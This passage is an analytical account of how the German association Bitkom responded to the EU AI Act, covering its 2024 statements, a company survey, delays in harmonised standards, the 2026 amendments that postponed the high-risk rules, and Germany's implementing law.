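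Still, the AI Act has a safeguard that the GDPR lacks. It follows EU product law, so a provider that has properly completed the conformity assessment for a high-risk system can in principle sell it in every member state. Complying with a harmonised standard also creates a presumption of conformity across the EU. The risk of divergence is greatest until such standards exist. For example, a German authority could treat the note-taking tool in the surgical robot as a safety component and a French one could disagree.

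### The statements of 30 January and 2 February 2024

Bitkom gave two rather different forecasts of the Act's effect on legal certainty within four days. On 30 January, when the German government was about to accept the Act, Wintergerst said its approval could improve the "urgently needed" legal certainty for companies. On 2 February, Dehmel said the Act in its current form would "hardly provide more legal certainty".

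The two statements can be reconciled. Read together, they mean that the Act's text alone will not create certainty but that applying it well might. Wintergerst said only that certainty *can* improve, and that this depended above all on how European and national authorities interpret and apply the rules. Dehmel set the same condition. In the German original, Bitkom connects her two sentences with the word *dafür* ("for that"): the Act will hardly bring more certainty, and *for that* a practicable interpretation is crucial. The English version drops the word, which makes her sound more dismissive.

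The timing probably explains the remaining difference in emphasis. On 30 January, weeks of doubt about Germany's vote were ending, and almost any decision was better than more uncertainty. By 2 February approval was almost certain, so Bitkom gained more from pressing the government on implementation than from welcoming the result. Dehmel never said what she was comparing the Act with. She was surely right if she meant a clear and well-coordinated law, but her claim is much more doubtful if she meant having no AI Act at all, and the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) took the opposite view.

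The German AI Association, which then represented more than 400 small companies, start-ups and entrepreneurs in AI, welcomed the deal the day after Rohleder had condemned it. Its *EU AI Act* (2023) called the agreement a decisive step "towards legal certainty and a common regulatory framework". But the association disliked the use of computing power to identify models with systemic risk, and it thought the vague additional criteria, which officials would have to keep updating, prolonged the uncertainty for providers. It also regretted that the deal contained no commitment to fund research.

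In January 2024, the KI Bundesverband warned that the Act's failure would do damage, mainly through delay. It thought that waiting for a new Commission could mean months of uncertainty for the introduction of AI products in conventional industry, and it asked whether a political signal was worth that uncertainty. It also insisted that the Act, if adopted, would need quick clarifications and adjustments.

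Bitkom and the KI Bundesverband held similar views of the Act's flaws, but the KI Bundesverband openly compared a flawed Act with no Act, while Bitkom mostly compared it with a better one. Their memberships may partly explain the difference. A young company that sells AI to industrial customers loses business while those customers wait to see what the law will be, and a delay hurts it more than it hurts a corporation with other products to sell.

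### What companies expected

Bitkom's *Jedes vierte Unternehmen beschäftigt sich mit dem AI Act* (2024), published on 9 September, presents a survey of 602 companies in Germany with 20 or more employees. Bitkom Research interviewed them by telephone from early June to late July (calendar weeks 23 to 30), finishing just before the Act entered into force. The interviewers asked for the person responsible for AI or, failing that, for digital technology, according to the full set of charts, Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland*. Bitkom Research weighted the answers to represent the economy as a whole and puts the margin of error at 4 percentage points.

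| Statement | Companies that fully or mostly agreed |
|---|---|
| We need help in dealing with the AI Act | 69% |
| The Act will make the development and use of AI legally secure | 62% |
| The Act will increase trust in AI | 53% |
| The Act will hinder the development of AI in Europe | 45% |
| The Act will hinder the use of AI in Europe | 41% |

A clear majority of companies, 62 percent, expected the Act to bring legal security, which Bitkom's Dehmel had said would hardly happen, but most of them had not yet looked at the Act. Only 3 percent of the 602 companies surveyed, or about 18, had studied it intensively, and another 21 percent were looking into it. A further 29 percent intended to do so, 16 percent did not, and 24 percent had never heard of it. Even if every company in the first two groups expected legal security, they would account for only 24 of the 62 percentage points.

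The 62 percent who expected legal security were expressing hope, or perhaps a general belief that laws create clarity, so their answers do not refute Dehmel. For the same reason, the fears of the 45 percent about AI development are not evidence that the Act hinders it. Companies' answers about themselves are more reliable, and they show that awareness was low and that 69 percent wanted help. At least 31 percent must have both wanted help and expected legal security, because the two shares add up to 131 percent. Bitkom quoted the 69 percent figure again in its June 2025 paper calling for a simpler Act, although a company can need help with a law without wanting it changed.

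Companies that already used generative AI were more worried about the law than companies overall. Among these users, 68 percent named legal hurdles and ambiguities as an obstacle, compared with 40 percent of all companies, and 82 percent feared future legal restrictions, compared with 39 percent. Only 55 companies in the sample used generative AI, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the gaps are too wide to be due to chance alone. The question did not ask about the AI Act specifically, and 73 percent of these users also named data protection requirements, which partly explains why Bitkom repeatedly raised the GDPR.

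## Demands for guidance, authorities and standards, and what came of them

By early 2024 Bitkom could no longer change the Act's requirements, but the EU and Germany still had to decide who would enforce them and how. Ralf Wintergerst set out Bitkom's demands in its statements of 13 March, 21 May and 31 July 2024.

### The demands of 2024

Wintergerst asked the Commission for guidelines that would avoid double regulation, and for a working AI Office. In July Bitkom added that the Office should consult industry representatives when drawing up the requirements for general-purpose models. Wintergerst also wanted the AI Board, where member states' representatives coordinate how they apply the Act, to start work quickly and prevent a patchwork of national rules.

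Bitkom made its longest list of demands to the German government. It wanted an early implementing law, so that companies would know what to expect, and a central authority with enough staff and money. In July it also asked for a clear division of tasks between the market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, and the bodies that assess products before they go on sale. Bitkom also wanted small companies and start-ups to get practical help from the authorities and access to regulatory sandboxes, supervised test spaces in which a company can try out an AI system before selling it.

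Bitkom's statements about the AI Office are inconsistent. In March Wintergerst called it "newly set up", but on 21 May and 31 July he asked the Commission to set up the "announced" Office soon. The Act defines the Office by reference to a Commission decision of 24 January 2024, so it formally existed by March. The Commission presented the Office's structure on 29 May, and the new units began work on 16 June. The May request made sense if Wintergerst meant an office with staff. By 31 July the request was out of date, and Bitkom had probably reused the sentence from the May statement.

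Wintergerst wanted restrained supervision mainly because so few German companies used AI. In March Bitkom put the share at 13 percent, although 82 percent of companies considered AI very important for the future competitiveness of the economy. Only 3 percent made central use of generative AI. In May Bitkom added that another 33 percent were planning or discussing using AI. These figures show how much AI use could still grow, but not that regulation was holding companies back, since the Act had not yet entered into force. They support the demand for practical help better than the one for restrained supervision.

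On 24 March 2024, two months before the Council's final vote, Bitkom also sent a 12-page submission to the Chancellery and the ministries for justice, digital affairs and transport, and economic affairs and climate. The Bundestag's lobby register lists it as SG2406130014 in *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2024). In its entry, Bitkom gives its aim as an implementing law that leaves the options for market intervention unused and stays as consistent as possible with other EU countries. In October 2024 Bitkom registered a second project, *Konkretisierung des AI Acts auf EU-Ebene* (2024), which covers EU guidelines, standards, the code of practice and clarifications for the financial sector.

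Other associations made similar demands. In May, Kilian (2024), speaking for the KI Bundesverband, asked the Bundestag's digital committee for lean implementation and clear responsibilities, so that approvals would not take longer than necessary. A month later, Bankenverband (2024), the association of private banks, published a paper that listed the authorities, the definition of AI and the fit with existing rules among the remaining tasks. So if Germany or the EU later met such a demand, that is not evidence that Bitkom in particular influenced the decision.

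### Why the high-risk rules depend on standards

In late 2024 Bitkom turned to a problem its earlier statements had hardly mentioned. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out what a high-risk system must achieve, for instance in risk management, accuracy and human oversight, but do not specify which tests a maker of hiring software should run or what error rate is acceptable. Harmonised standards should supply that detail.

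CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, write the standards for the Act in a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023, before Parliament had adopted its position on the Act, so the committee began work while the Act's requirements could still change.

Experts on the committee first agree on a draft. The national members and other interested parties can then comment on it in the enquiry stage, and a formal vote normally follows. A published standard brings the presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has checked whether it accurately reflects the law.

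The work soon fell behind. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the first deadline for the standards was April 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission issued a new request and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month when the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the Act were due to apply. Even if the committee had met this deadline, companies would have had no time to adopt the standards.

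### From a warning to a request for delay

Bitkom's *Status und Herausforderungen bei der Standardisierung von Hochrisiko-Anforderungen der KI-VO*, published in December 2024, warned that the standards might appear only shortly before the rules applied, or even afterwards. Because AI products take a long time to develop, companies would have to design them without knowing the technical requirements and perhaps rebuild them later at great cost. In the worst case, they would not start developing them at all. Bitkom also pointed out that most of the affected companies were not on the standards committees and so could not see the drafts.

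This is a strong argument, especially for small companies that cannot spare an engineer for years of committee meetings. Bitkom welcomed the Commission's early involvement in JTC 21, but complained that its non-technical representatives influenced the technical debates and made some experts reluctant to speak openly. This complaint is weaker, because the Commission later decides whether a standard satisfies the law, and experts who learn of its objections early may avoid a rejection.

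Bitkom also wanted more general standards that the medical, car and IT industries could each apply in their own way, and it expected this to speed up the work. But a general standard leaves more for each company to interpret, and Bitkom wanted standards largely because companies did not know how to interpret the law.

In May 2025, Bitkom's *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* called for at least 24 more months for all high-risk requirements, a delay the December paper had not requested. The May paper also asked JTC 21 to pursue fewer projects and to build on international standards that companies already use, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, for which 1.25 million sites worldwide hold certificates.

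Bitkom suggested using ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, for risk management. Reusing them would save work, but they do not fit the Act exactly. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own, while the Act covers harm to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a bank can manage its risk of loan losses well and still treat some applicants unfairly.

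Bitkom gave its reasons for the 24 months in its June 2025 paper on simplifying the Act. According to internal JTC 21 estimates, the first standards might not be ready before mid-2026 and the full set not before December 2026. Bitkom also cited a study by Kilian and co-authors to say that complying with a single standard often takes more than 12 months, and it expected around 35 standards to matter. It wanted fines postponed by 24 months as well.

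These figures support a longer delay for the listed uses than for AI in regulated products. Twelve months from December 2026 is December 2027, 16 months after the original date for the listed uses but only four months after the one for AI in regulated products. Bitkom could reply that 35 standards take longer to adopt than one, although companies can work on several at once and few will need all of them.

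In its June paper, Bitkom also asked the legislators to delete Article 41, which lets the Commission write "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. Bitkom argued that the mere possibility of such specifications discourages companies from investing in standardisation. In a footnote, however, it conceded that common specifications carry a presumption of conformity and that companies may face a greater burden if they have to prove compliance another way. Deleting the article would have removed the fallback for the situation Bitkom was complaining about and left the detailed requirements to committees in which industry has a strong voice.

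### The EU amendments of 2026

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package that amends several laws at once. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed in the night before 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the result on 16 June, as the Council recorded in *Ergebnis der ersten Lesung des Europäischen Parlaments* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

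The new dates appear in the Council's announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service published as *Artificial Intelligence*. Bitkom got a delay for both groups of high-risk systems, but a shorter one than it had asked for.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date under Bitkom's minimum demand | New date | Delay granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
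| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The legislators largely shared Bitkom's diagnosis. In the recitals of the amending regulation, the European Union attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to late standards and the slow setup of national authorities and conformity assessment. This does not show that Bitkom caused the delay. EU leaders had already called for simplification in October 2024, seven months before Bitkom asked for the 24 months, and the recitals mention only consultations with stakeholders in general.

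Bitkom (2026) gave the deal a mixed verdict on 7 May. Susanne Dehmel called it a good signal for industrial AI and said the urgently needed delay would create more legal certainty. She was also pleased that it avoided duplicate testing and documentation, but said the compromise fell short of what was possible and necessary.

Dehmel objected that the best solution applied only to machinery. The Act no longer applies directly to products under the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. In June 2025 Bitkom had asked for a similar arrangement for every product law under which the Act applied directly, and wanted cars exempted altogether. Dehmel now named medical devices and radio equipment as the next candidates.

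For medical devices, toys, lifts and some other products, the legislators took a more cautious approach. The Commission can limit particular requirements of the AI Act where the product law already gives equivalent protection. The Council considered this an effective answer to overlaps, but manufacturers benefit only after the Commission has identified an overlap and adopted a measure. Bitkom had asked for guidelines against double regulation in May 2024. Two years later, the amendments obliged the Commission to meet part of this request by publishing guidance to help companies in these sectors comply with as little burden as possible.

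Another amendment settles a question the medical-technology associations had raised. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance, and add that being part of a regulated product is not enough. The speech-recognition tool that only documents the steps of an operation should therefore no longer count as a safety component of the surgical robot.

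Bitkom was less successful on other points. It had asked for well-designed sandboxes in 2024, but the amendments give national authorities until 2 August 2027 to set them up. Dehmel also wanted more time for companies that use generative AI to meet the transparency requirements, because guidance on them was due only shortly before they applied. The legislators refused and even shortened the grace period for providers, who must build in technical solutions for marking AI-generated content by 2 December 2026. Her warning about the timing was justified. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission's guidelines on transparency and on classifying high-risk systems were still drafts in late July, and the transparency rules took effect on 2 August.

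In Parliament, Renew Europe and several groups to its right thought the simplification did not go far enough, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

### The standards after the delay

To catch up, CEN and CENELEC had meanwhile decided to let the AI standards skip the formal vote if the enquiry ends positively, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version of the standard. The two organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but companies may have to adopt a first version with known weaknesses that the committee has not yet corrected.

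The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). In June, CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed it as not harmonised, so the presumption of conformity did not yet apply.

Other central standards were further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft out for enquiry in May 2026. Its cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, entered enquiry that month, with publication planned for 12 January 2027.

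On that schedule the full set cannot be ready before 2027, so Bitkom was right in June 2025 to doubt that it would be finished before December 2026. The new deadline is also tight for companies with a system on the Act's list. They would have less than 11 months between the publication of the cybersecurity standard and 2 December 2027, and the Commission's review would take up part of that time. Bitkom had said that companies often need more than 12 months for one standard. Makers of regulated products are in a much better position because they have until August 2028.

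### The German implementing law

Germany was also late. The Act required member states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the federal cabinet adopted a bill only on 11 February 2026, as Bitkom noted that day in *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026). The early federal election of February 2025 probably explains part of the delay.

The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026. On 10 July the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, let it pass without calling for mediation (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The law entered into force on 29 July, almost exactly two years after Wintergerst asked for an early proposal.

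The final *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The agency supervises AI systems unless the law names another authority. It is also the single point of contact, receives complaints and runs a coordination centre for the other authorities.

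The exceptions are considerable. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in regulated financial services, and the authorities that already monitor products such as medical devices also monitor the AI in them. The federal states supervise their own public bodies and the use of AI by media services for journalism or advertising. An independent chamber within the Federal Network Agency oversees sensitive systems, including those for law enforcement, migration and the courts, although its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents.

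Bitkom therefore got a central authority, though not the only one. Bitkom (2026) accepted this structure. Dehmel called it a pragmatic step given Germany's complicated division of powers, and said companies now knew who was responsible for what. But she warned that the 16 federal states could produce 16 different interpretations, for example when their public bodies use AI.

That risk is fairly narrow. A company that sells hiring software to private employers deals with the Federal Network Agency wherever in Germany its customers are, but one that sells the same software to public offices in several states may have to deal with a different authority in each. Manufacturers can also face state authorities, because the law leaves product supervision with bodies designated under federal or state law, but they already deal with those bodies.

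Bitkom had tried to change the bill before the vote. In *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*, Pawelczyk (2026) told the Bundestag's digital committee that 93 percent of companies considered the effort of implementing the Act rather high or very high. He asked for a uniform federal solution in place of the states' powers, or at least binding coordination. He wanted one authority to take the lead where several could act against the same provider. He also asked for a council of business experts and a clause against "gold-plating", meaning national rules or interpretations stricter than EU law requires.

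None of these requests appears in the final law in the form he proposed. The provision on the states' public bodies keeps the wording he had criticised in the bill, and each state may still name a single contact but does not have to. The coordination centre is to work towards uniform answers to general legal questions but cannot impose them. BaFin's orders still take effect at once even if a company challenges them in court, although Pawelczyk had wanted to limit this to cases of immediate risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. His statement is one of the few places where specific Bitkom demands can be compared with a legal text, and the comparison shows little sign that Bitkom influenced these points.

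The law meets several of Bitkom's broader demands from 2024. The Federal Network Agency must provide information and guidance, particularly for small companies and start-ups, and run at least one sandbox. If a provider applies to test a high-risk system under real conditions outside a sandbox and receives no answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved. The law sets no staff numbers, so it does not guarantee that the authorities will have the staff Bitkom asked for.

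The consumer federation vzbv represents people who may be refused a loan or an insurance policy by an AI system. For them, an accessible complaints procedure and effective sanctions matter more than a light burden on providers. The law requires the Federal Network Agency to run a barrier-free complaints system and forward each case to the right authority. It also extends whistleblower protection to reports of breaches of the AI Act. But it rules out fines against public bodies, which leaves people with less leverage when a government office uses a faulty system.

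The government must review the structure of authorities within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and again within three years. For the second review, it must consider the views of companies and consumer organisations and ask the authorities whether they have enough staff and money. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act will have applied for less than two months when the first review is due.
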